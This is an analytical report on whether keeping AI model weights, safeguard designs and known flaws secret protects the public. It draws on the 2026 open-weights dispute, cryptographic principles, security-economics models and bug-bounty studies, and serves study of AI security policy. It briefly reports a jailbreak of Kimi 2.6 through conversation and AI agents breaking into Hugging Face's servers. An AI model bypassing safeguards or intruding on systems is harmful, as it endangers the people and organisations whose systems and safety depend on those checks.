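# Can secrecy keep AI safe when attackers and defenders have the same access?

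## What secrecy means in AI safety and what the dispute is about

Secrecy in AI safety is the practice of protecting the public from an AI model by limiting who may hold it, test it or learn where it fails. Developers guard the model's *weights* most closely. These are the billions of numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. With a *hosted model*, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers, so it can monitor users, change the model or cut off their access. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. "Open source" is a broader term, since a company can publish the weights but withhold the code and data behind them.

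Developers who keep their weights private also put *safeguards* around the model, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. They also pay for *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail so that the developer can find flaws before attackers do. Critics doubt that a small closed team can test a model as well as a worldwide community could, and argue that secrecy fails once attackers can use equally good models. Supporters of restriction reply that a company can recover from releasing a model late, but nobody can recall a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it.

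### The letter and the reply

In July 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel among the largest AI companies, prompted by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models. Officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that on July 24 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight models.

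Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the same letter (2026) listed more than 270, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Much of the letter is about cheaper access for small firms, more competition, and customers' ability to leave a supplier. Its security case has two main claims. The first is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and simulate attacks. The second is that if many teams can examine a model, they will find its vulnerabilities and build better protections than its maker would alone. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates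 single points of failure. They also concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Anthropic's chief executive replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), which the company published under his name. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access and competition but disagreed with both of their security claims. He denied that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as a field where attack might far outpace defence. He proposed mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed,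 before release.

The two texts are closer than the press coverage suggested. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and never used the word "necessarily", though elsewhere they state flatly that open models broaden defensive capability. Amodei did not claim that openness always hurts. They disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. The signatories want restrictions only against demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants test results before a model's weights are released.

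Both sides stand to gain from the policies they recommend. As GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explained, Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to systems that only they control, while open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI took both sides within a week. It warned policymakers about powerful open weights on July 22, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and signed the letter that weekend. The White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of presenting its business model as safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that this had never been his goal. In October, with Anthropic expected to list its shares, its top sales executive outside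 the United States said that open models carry more risk "by definition". Bergen and Mackenzie, in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, reported the remark alongside the growing competition Anthropic faces from such models. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which claims are false.

The arguments in this exchange were much the same as in 2023, although three years of better models had changed the stakes. When Meta released Llama 2 that year, Mark Zuckerberg argued that more people can scrutinise open software and fix what they find. Vox printed the standard reply that OpenAI can repair a fault in ChatGPT, but a fault in a model that a million people have downloaded remains in their copies. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee the same month that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands", as NDTV's *AI Godfather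 Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) recalled.

### Three things a developer can hide

A developer can separately publish or keep secret a model's weights, the design of its safeguards, and its known flaws. But both camps tend to speak of openness as if a developer could only be more or less open overall.

The case for hiding weights is mainly about keeping outsiders from obtaining a copy of the model. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the danger is not that outsiders can see the model but "that outsiders can possess it". Someone with a copy can change it in private and keep using an old version after the developer has discovered a serious vulnerability in it, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

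The design of the safeguards includes the topics a filter covers, the score at which it blocks a request, and the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. An attacker who knows these rules can test ways around them in advance. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They know of no good analogue in computer security, where publishing how a system works does not normally make it less effective. Still, if the rules of a hosted model leak, the developer can write new ones within a week.

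Secrecy can also apply to known flaws. The most serious kind in a language model is a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests. Security researchers usually handle flaws through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, and then tells the public. The alternative, *full disclosure*, is to publish everything immediately. Coordinated disclosure justifies secrecy only for as long as a fix takes, and it depends on the maintainer responding. The security firm Mindgard, which bypassed the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 through conversation, said it had reported the method to Moonshot and heard nothing back, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

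An argument for hiding one of these things does not carry over to the others. Nobody can recall published weights, but this does not justify concealing how a filter works, because the developer can change the filter. Maintainers need some weeks to patch a flaw, but weights can't be withheld on those grounds, since no patch is coming that would make them safe to publish. The same goes for arguments for openness. The signatories of the July letter appeal to open-source software, where transparency proved more secure than obscurity. That record comes from letting people read a design and report its faults. Publishing a capable model's weights does this too, but it also gives every reader a working copy of whatever the model can do, and the history of open-source code is much weaker evidence about that second effect.

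The three can be called *procedural secrecy* when a developer relies on them for safety. The protection comes from rules about who may see, test or discuss a system, rather than from the system's ability to withstand people who know how it works. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of protection since the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In an 1883 article, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. In the modern form given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cryptographic system must lie in the choice of its keys alone, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. A key is a short piece of information, such as a password, that selects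 one of a vast number of ways to scramble a message. If a spy copies the key, the army can switch to another, and the stolen one will not unscramble later messages.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the same idea into mathematics after the Second World War. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. The sender picks a key *i* and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities and lacks only the value of *i*.

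Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. Suppose the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender is using. One type is a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another and has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If the other two types are equally likely and have about as many keys, concealing the type triples the number of possibilities, which is like adding about half a digit to a 27-digit key. Hiding the design of a well-made cipher therefore helps, but very little. Shannon also replied that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

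Kerckhoffs advised designers to plan as if the enemy already had their cipher, but he did not ask armies to publish their ciphers. A company can therefore follow his advice without publishing anything.

The advice also fits AI models imperfectly. A trained refusal has nothing like a cipher's key, a short secret that separates the people who may have the answer from those who may not. When a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, only its learned behaviour protects the answer, and anyone who works out how to get around that behaviour can obtain it. Account checks do rely on something like a key, a credential the developer can revoke. Petitcolas draws a more general lesson from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements, which is that any secret is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few of them and they should be easy to replace. The rules of a filter on a hosted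 model meet that standard. Weights fall far short of it, because a stolen model keeps working after the developer trains a new one, whereas a stolen key is useless once the key is changed. Read this way, the principle does not require developers to publish weights, but it implies that a safety plan that depends on keeping them secret has no fallback if they leak.

### Why hiding a design helps and relying on it does not

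Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers could learn from the security community's long fight over "security by obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because attackers do not know how it works. They concede that obscurity as one layer among several is "correct". If a company builds the best protections it can and also keeps quiet about them, attackers may well have a harder time, because they first have to work out what they are facing.

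Hall and colleagues call relying mainly on obscurity risky at best, and at worst a source of false confidence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and hiding the system does not stop a patient attacker from finding it. They also argue that, over years, opacity has "externalities" that indirectly weaken designs, because designers miss what they could learn from publication. Engineers who must publish their assumptions learn quickly when one of them is wrong, and designers who read about another team's failure avoid repeating it. The American standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic tools through public contests in which every entrant must describe its candidate in full and outsiders try to break it. A company that keeps everything private forgoes this help and often turns it away. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid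 or discourage the research that would find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

The paper distills a profession's experience, much of which, by its own account, lives in "folklore and institutional memory". It does not measure how many more flaws are removed from an open design than from a closed one. It also includes a caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. According to the paper, security by transparency, its term for the alternative to secrecy, does not require disclosing every detail, and most security researchers want flaws disclosed in stages, with the public told last. On misuse, the paper draws only "limited parallels" between AI and the privacy tools that security researchers have defended in the past. It also cites a suggestion that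 AI resembles biosecurity more than software because AI's vulnerabilities are so difficult to fix.

Their argument is therefore strong against a developer who conceals its safeguards and threatens the people who probe them, but much weaker as a case for publishing model weights, which was the question in July 2026.

### Three meanings of "the same access"

Critics of secrecy often say that it fails once attackers and defenders have the same access. *Shared access* here means that both can use the same model, or equally capable ones, on the same terms. This can happen in three ways, which leave a developer with very different amounts to hide.

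Attackers and defenders may both be customers of one hosted model. The developer then still has all three secrets and can see what people ask. Anthropic banned accounts after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, and CBS News pointed out that the discovery depended on seeing this traffic. But defenders meet the same refusals as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer, Hugging Face had to turn to open-weight models because closed ones blocked its investigation. A developer can reduce this problem with *trusted access*, a scheme that deliberately ends equal access by giving vetted defenders capabilities withheld from the public.

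If both attackers and defenders have the model's weights, most of the secrecy is gone. Attackers can run the model on their own hardware, where no one logs their requests, and can study and remove the safeguards trained into it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless". The developer may still keep its training data and methods secret. It can also keep quiet about a flaw it has found, but attackers can search for the same flaw with the same tools for as long as they like.

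In the remaining case, each side can build an equivalent model or obtain one from someone else. Attackers can then have the capability even if the developer's own weights are perfectly secure. Distillation is one way to get it, and Amodei believes it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Secrecy here protects the developer's lead, so it becomes less valuable as the lead shrinks. Analysts use the term *marginal risk* for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. When a rival's equivalent model is already free to download, the marginal risk of publishing one's own may be small. A model's specific flaws are still worth keeping secret, because an attacker cannot find them by studying a different model unless the two share a weakness.

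So "attackers have the same access" may describe a case where a developer has lost almost nothing, or one where secrecy is nearly pointless. The July letter shifts between these meanings. Its signatories ask that defenders have models about as capable as the attackers'. Hosted or trusted access could in principle provide that, but the signatories conclude in favour of open weights, which is a larger request.

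### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for openness, in the form that bears on weights, is an argument from many testers:

1. A capable model has dangerous flaws that its developer's own team will miss.
2. A large outside community, if it has the weights, will find many of them.
3. Someone can fix the flaws that the community finds, and the fixes will reach the copies people use.
4. The access that makes this possible helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.
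5. Narrower arrangements, such as hosted testing or trusted access, would not bring most of the same benefit.
6. Therefore publishing the weights makes the public safer than withholding them.

Premise 4 is a claim about the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a given piece of knowledge or capability helps attackers or defenders more. Premise 5 is unstated in the July letter, but without it the argument supports only wider testing, which Amodei also wants.

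The case for restriction is an argument from irreversible release:

1. Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them or force a repair on the copies.
2. Some models can, or will soon, help people do very great harm, and safeguards will not prevent this once attackers hold the weights.
3. Attackers could not soon get an equivalent model elsewhere, so withholding this one keeps the capability from them for a meaningful time.
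4. A later release can recover most of what the public loses by waiting.
5. Therefore a developer should withhold the weights of such a model until there is good evidence that releasing it is safe.

Premise 4 depends on *option value*, the value of postponing an irreversible choice until one knows more. A developer who waits can still publish next year, but publication cannot be undone.

The letter's signatories accept the opening premise of the argument from irreversible release almost explicitly. They have good reason to dispute the premise about equivalent models, and Kimi K3 gave them considerable evidence against it. If attackers can download a model nearly as strong from Moonshot, an American company that withholds its own weights delays them very little. But Kimi K3 also weakens the letter's claim about defence, because defenders can download it too.

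## When openness helps attackers and defenders equally

The case for open weights requires that access help defenders at least as much as attackers. Programmers had the same argument about source code twenty years earlier. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions about how testing removes flaws, opening a system makes no difference to its security in the long run. Attackers find flaws faster in an open system, but so do defenders, and the two effects cancel.

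Anderson thought the choice between openness and secrecy could still matter in practice. He compared his theorem to one in economics, by which every well-behaved auction design raises the same revenue on average under ideal conditions. Revenue from real auctions varies enormously. When European governments sold mobile-phone spectrum, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria got very little. Auction designers can use the theorem to work out which departures from the ideal to look for, and Anderson wanted people to use his the same way when considering secrecy.

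### Why the advantage cancels

Take a program with many flaws, and let Eᵢ be the rate at which an hour of random testing exposes flaw *i*. The probability that the flaw survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers therefore remove the obvious flaws early and spend longer and longer on the rest. An attacker who arrives after *t* hours can exploit only the survivors, and succeeds at the rate

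E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt).

Each term shrinks exponentially, but the sum shrinks much more slowly, because rarer flaws always remain. The easiest case to follow is a program with about as many flaws that show up once in 100 to 1,000 hours as flaws that show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on up the scale. The density of flaws with rate ε is then K/ε, and the sum becomes

E(t) ≈ ∫ ε (K/ε) e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

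K reflects the quality of the code before testing. Under this formula, doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. Anderson's appendix derives the same formula from a more general argument borrowed from statistical mechanics. The formula agrees with a rule safety engineers already knew from experience: software needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it runs for 100,000 hours between failures.

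Now suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If it hampers attackers alone, their success rate drops to K/(λt). But if the testers work under the same secrecy, their *t* hours achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved with full access. They leave behind flaws that a fully informed attacker would hit at the rate K/(t/λ) = λK/t. The actual attacker is λ times slower than that, and so succeeds at the rate

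(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t,

which is the rate for an open system. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. At 5, a flaw that once took ten minutes to find takes almost an hour, for the tester and the attacker alike.

The theorem assumes that a system has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and follow the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that the maintainer fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. The proof also assumes that old flaws do not come back.

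Anderson considered a company whose staff can read the source code. He wrote that dozens of them might test a large product for months, but that tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the source. The users' hours soon outweigh the staff's, even if λ is 100. His result therefore still roughly holds for a closed product if outsiders do most of the testing and the company acts on what they report.

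### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson lists more than a dozen ways in which real systems depart from the ideal, and many concern repair. The formula K/t describes a long-run balance, but much of the damage happens before a fix arrives. IBM used to wait until customers had reported a bug in its mainframe operating systems eight times before fixing it. Customers also put off installing patches for fear of breaking something, and when Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited flaws that already had a patch. Companies also stalled for their own reasons, and one vendor spent the whole grace period Anderson's team had given it arguing about which department was to blame.

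Openness can also change the quality of the code and the testing. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the open-source system GNU/Linux, so by the formula alone it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. But each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, and Anderson suspected that better code or more effective testing had made up the difference for Linux. Hostile testers, however, are often much better than friendly ones. For example, German students who lost legal access to *Star Trek* in the early 1990s worked hard to break Sky TV's encryption.

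Flaws are not always independent either. For some twenty years, few outsiders studied the design of the special processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had long kept attackers away, but it had also left related weaknesses in place for them to find together.

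For AI, the most important exception to this equality is a system with a very large number of very rare flaws. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one and finds it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker will use is one in a thousand. Twenty times as much testing raises that chance to about 2 percent. Extra testers therefore add almost no protection, while anything that speeds up attackers is fully harmful. If the prompts that defeat a language model's refusals are similarly numerous and rare, the argument that many testers make a system safer fails when each repair blocks only one prompt, but holds when one repair blocks thousands of related prompts.

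### When only the developer's staff have full access

In Anderson's theorem, secrecy slows attackers and defenders equally. But an AI company's staff still have access to the weights, the filter rules and the list of known flaws. In the extreme case, they do all the testing that leads to repairs, so secrecy slows only attackers. This report extends Anderson's model to that case below, using illustrative numbers.

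Let *t* be the hours of testing that lead to repairs while the system is closed. Opening the system multiplies those hours by *m*, because outsiders join in, and multiplies attackers' effort by *a*, because more of them can try. It also removes the factor λ. The rates of successful attack are

closed: K/(λt)  open: aK/(mt).

Openness gives the lower rate when *m* is greater than aλ. K and *t* don't appear in this condition, so the system's initial quality and the amount of past testing don't affect which policy gives the lower rate, unless openness itself improves the quality.

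If K = 1, t = 1,000, λ = 5, a = 4 and m = 20, the closed system has one successful attack per 5,000 hours. The open system faces four times the attacking effort but has had twenty times as much testing followed by repairs, so its rate is the same. With these values, the open system needs a twentyfold increase in useful testing to match the closed one.

Under shared access, λ falls to 1 because secrecy no longer slows attackers, and *a* falls to 1 because openness brings in no new ones. Attackers now succeed against the closed system once every 1,000 hours and against the open one once every 20,000.

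| Situation | Hours per successful attack, closed | Hours per successful attack, open |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy slows attackers (λ = 5, a = 4, m = 20) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, but only a quarter of outsiders' testing leads to repairs (m = 5.75) | 5,000 | about 1,440 |
| Shared access (λ = 1, a = 1, m = 20) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Shared access, and openness adds no useful testing (m = 1) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

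The second row shows what happens when testers do not report what they find. A twentyfold increase means outsiders put in 19 hours for every hour the staff do, but only the flaws that are reported and repaired count towards *m*. If outsiders keep most of their findings to themselves, or the developer ignores them, openness is much worse than effective secrecy, though it would still be better under shared access.

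The 20,000-hour figure depends on two conditions that often fail. First, λ must be 1 for this system's flaws, as when thieves have copied the weights and honest researchers have not; an equally capable model with different flaws is not enough. Second, *m* must stay at 20. If a comparable model is already free to download, many of the researchers who would have tested this one may be busy with the other, and *m* shrinks along with λ and *a*. Shared access therefore removes most of the case for secrecy, but openness helps only if people test the system and someone repairs the flaws they find.

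### Swire's four cases

Anderson's model compares whole systems, but a developer with a particular secret needs to know what publishing it would do. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) starts from two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". He asks how much attackers learn from a disclosure that they would not have learned otherwise, and how much it improves the defence by teaching people how to fix a weakness or alerting more of them to it. The answers to these two questions give four cases.

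| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy works less well the more often attackers can try. A hidden trap around a military base works well against the first assault, because the attackers learn about it only by falling into it. Secrecy works much less well for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, which attackers can easily probe many times. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a variable L in Swire's draft for how much an attacker learns from each attack. It calls the model "semi-mathematical" because the model ranks such quantities as high or low without assigning them numbers.

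Swire's case for disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. Secrecy suits an army, which can identify its own members and order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure does more good when many independent parties use a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to act.

Placing a developer's secrets in Swire's table takes some judgement, because he was not writing about AI. If a model has a dangerous capability that no other model offers, publishing its weights helps attackers a great deal. If defenders can also use that capability for protection, as they can when it finds bugs in software, this is the information-sharing case, and the developer should look for a way to share it with defenders alone. If they cannot, as Amodei fears is true in biology, it is the military case. Once an equivalent model is free to download, publication moves closer to the public-domain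 case, because neither side gains much from it.

The safeguards of a hosted model resemble a firewall. Attackers can send thousands of prompts and learn from each refusal, so hiding how a filter works protects it less over time. The developer can slow this learning by closing suspicious accounts, so each attempt risks the loss of an account. Publishing the general design still fits the open-source case if outsiders have improvements to suggest. But the exact score at which a filter blocks a request is more like a password, which Swire says nobody should disclose.

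A known flaw belongs in the information-sharing case until someone fixes it, because the same description helps an attacker exploit it and a maintainer repair it. With a hosted model, the developer is the only maintainer and can order the repair, so a private report brings most of the benefit. With an open-weight model, thousands of firms may be running copies and nobody has a list of them, so all of Swire's conditions for wide disclosure hold. A flaw therefore needs more publicity in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, even though the fix is harder to deliver.

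### Who stays away and who is delayed

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses a game to model how volunteers decide whether to test a system, a decision that neither Anderson nor Swire models. A volunteer who faces legal threats or months of reverse engineering may choose another target. Sunoo Park also worked on the paper by Hall and colleagues, which defended the profession's distrust of obscurity without a formal model.

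In the game, hackers choose which system to search, and whoever finds a flaw first collects a reward. Good hackers report flaws, while bad ones exploit or sell them and usually earn more. Searching the open system costs nothing and searching the closed one costs *k*. A hacker whose reward is *V* picks the closed system only if the chance of being first is more than *k/V* higher there. If *k* is 1, a good hacker with a reward of 2 needs a chance more than 50 percentage points higher, while a bad hacker with a reward of 10 needs one more than 10 points higher. The same search cost therefore deters good hackers more than bad ones.

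Park and Park prove that this holds with many hackers and many systems. If there are enough hackers, and very high rewards are more common among the bad ones, then a good hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely. This breaks Anderson's symmetry in favour of openness. But the model leaves out the company's own staff, who can search a closed system at no extra cost, and it doesn't cover what happens after a flaw is found. The proof also doesn't apply directly to open systems that cost everyone a little to search, and running a large AI model on one's own hardware is not free. Park and Park argue that the conclusion should still hold in practice for such systems. They call their analysis the first rigorous model of security by obscurity, but they cite two other papers by Anderson and not his equivalence theorem.

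A model can also help people find flaws in other people's software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both have access to the same model. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each round lasts a week, and the AI model determines the chance that a step succeeds.

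When both sides move from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the far stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total outcome barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one week of a fully exposed exploit. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. Another possible cause, based on their own estimates, is that the stronger model speeds up attackers more than defenders. With GPT-4o, the average waiting times add up to about 35 weeks for a defender to ship a patch and about 39 for an attacker to have an exploit. With Mythos Preview, the defender needs about 10 weeks and the attacker about 7, because the estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rose more than sixfold while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly tripled.

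The defender does much better with a head start. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers are still using the previous model, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's outcome improves to −9.47. These figures depend on inputs from a single language model, GPT-5.1, which played all five expert roles. The game also models at most three flaws and lets the developer keep attackers a generation behind for as long as it wants.

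Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that last assumption. Attackers may steal weights, distil a hosted model or download a foreign one, and defenders without money or contacts may take longer to find a substitute than a state agency does. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After one year of restriction, roughly 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have one. Releasing the model today would therefore raise the defenders' chance of having it by 50 percentage points and the attackers' by 39. If defenders are the faster group, release can favour attackers heavily, and in another of his examples it adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

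A head start helps defenders little when attackers catch up quickly. If selected defenders need two years on average to put protections in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year window gives the defenders only an 11 percent chance of being protected in time.

Commey also counts opportunists, who would misuse a model they could download but would never steal or distil one. Release gives them almost the whole capability at once. He compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards come out best in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. Commey notes that these shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges he chose. Permanent controlled access comes out best in 7.7 percent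 of cases under narrower ranges and 32.3 percent under wider ones. His model is more useful for deciding which quantities to measure than for choosing a policy.

A developer may decide how open to make its model without considering attack and defence. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a company's choice of openness depends on how it splits revenue with the firms that build on the model.

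### Unrepaired flaws and single catastrophes

More testing lowers the attack rate only if repairs work and last. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives an upper limit on the remaining risk when they do. Suppose a system is open to N attacks, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each remaining one in every round, every repair works, and later updates never undo it. The probability that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each per round, this limit is about 4 percent after 1,000 rounds.

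If developers keep adding longer inputs and new tools, the list of attacks keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that developers can then eventually block each particular attack and still be vulnerable to some other attack at every moment. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) concludes that faster testing may not help either if repair teams are already overloaded. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds a similar sharp threshold, with the expected number of exploits staying finite only while attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

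In the extreme case where nobody can repair anything, testing no longer lowers the attack rate, so K/t disappears from the comparison. Openness then multiplies successful attacks by aλ, which is 20 with the numbers above. Under shared access it multiplies them by 1, so it does no further damage, but testing brings no benefit either.

Rates are also a poor guide when one success is enough for disaster. The lowest rate in the worked example was one successful attack per 20,000 hours, which, if it held steady, would give about a 35 percent chance of at least one success within a year. For fraud or spam, going from one success per 1,000 hours to one per 20,000 would prevent 95 percent of the harm. If a single success caused an engineered epidemic, neither rate would be acceptable, and knowing which policy has the lower rate would not settle whether to release the model.

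Commey accounts for such harm with a separate charge for irreversible losses. If the charge is large enough, open release is worse than control no matter how quickly attackers can find a substitute. He takes the cost of catastrophe as an input, so his model doesn't determine how large the charge should be. The charge should cover only the marginal risk of the release.

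## What many outside testers find that a small closed team does not

In the extension of Anderson's model, openness is worthwhile only if *m*, the factor by which outsiders increase the testing that leads to repairs, is greater than aλ. In the model, an hour of testing has the same value no matter who does it. If that were right, a company could match any number of outside testers by paying its own staff to test for longer.

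Testers differ, though, in what they know and how they work. A team that works in English won't discover what a model does in Amharic, and a good programmer may read a dangerous answer about fermentation without noticing the danger. These differences matter because, beyond the few flaws that anyone would find, there are a great many that hardly anyone would. A team soon deals with the flaws its own habits and training lead it to, then spends more and more of its time rechecking what it has already covered. Someone with different habits will start elsewhere. The programmer Eric Raymond put an optimistic version of this idea into a slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which researchers have since checked against records of real software flaws.

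### Paying strangers to look

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* They used the date and size of every reward up to February 2016. The number of bugs found in a programme grew with the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. By that rule, a programme with twice as many researchers finds about 2.1 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many finds about 12.6 times as many. Returns to adding people did not diminish at the sizes these programmes reached.

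Rewards rose as bugs became harder to find, but an individual researcher's chance of finding another in the same bounty programme fell faster, so the expected payoff at the tenth find was little more than a third of that at the first. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that Anderson helped to develop in 1999, in which each tester is like a slightly different environment for the software and finds different bugs. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

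Outside testers also have limited attention. Ten weeks after launch, the typical programme was getting about 40 percent as many discoveries as in its first week, and new programmes drew researchers away from old ones. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. An AI company that publishes a model in the same month as three rivals will probably have to compete with them for testers.

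The figure of 1.10 comes from comparing programmes, and nobody assigned researchers to them at random. A company with a large, buggy website may attract more researchers because there is more to find. The study also had no data on how many hours researchers spent. But the sample is directly relevant to the dispute over weights, because the 35 programmes included those of Twitter and the Russian social network VKontakte. Outsiders found plenty of bugs in both services, although neither company had published its service's source code.

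*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared what staff and outsiders found in the same product. The study covered 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48 percent of the Chromium reports and 30 percent of the Firefox ones.

Staff and outsiders found different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that went past the edge of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that kept using memory it had already released. About 79 percent of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned the stable releases that ordinary people use, compared with 50 percent of staff reports. Outsiders also reported more of the flaws rated critical. Anybody can read the code of either browser, so these differences must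 come from the people or the tools they used rather than from access.

Different testers also rarely found the same flaw. A second person independently reported only 8.6 percent of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases and 9.3 percent of those in Firefox's. These rates would have been higher if the developers had not fixed the flaws, because a fix usually ends the search. But fixes to stable releases took more than ten weeks on average, which gave others a fair amount of time to find the same flaw.

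If two honest testers seldom find the same flaw, a company benefits from recruiting more of them. But an honest tester and an attacker may also seldom find the same flaw. In that case testers will rarely beat attackers to one, and many repairs will close holes that no attacker was going to use. Some earlier writers even argued against looking for flaws at all, since a patch tells attackers where the hole was. Atefi and colleagues reply that this argument works only if rediscovery is negligible, which it isn't in their data.

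The researchers also tried to check directly whether outside testers look where attackers look. They could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. In Firefox, outside testers seldom reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. The researchers acknowledge that with so few cases the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that every report prevents an attack.

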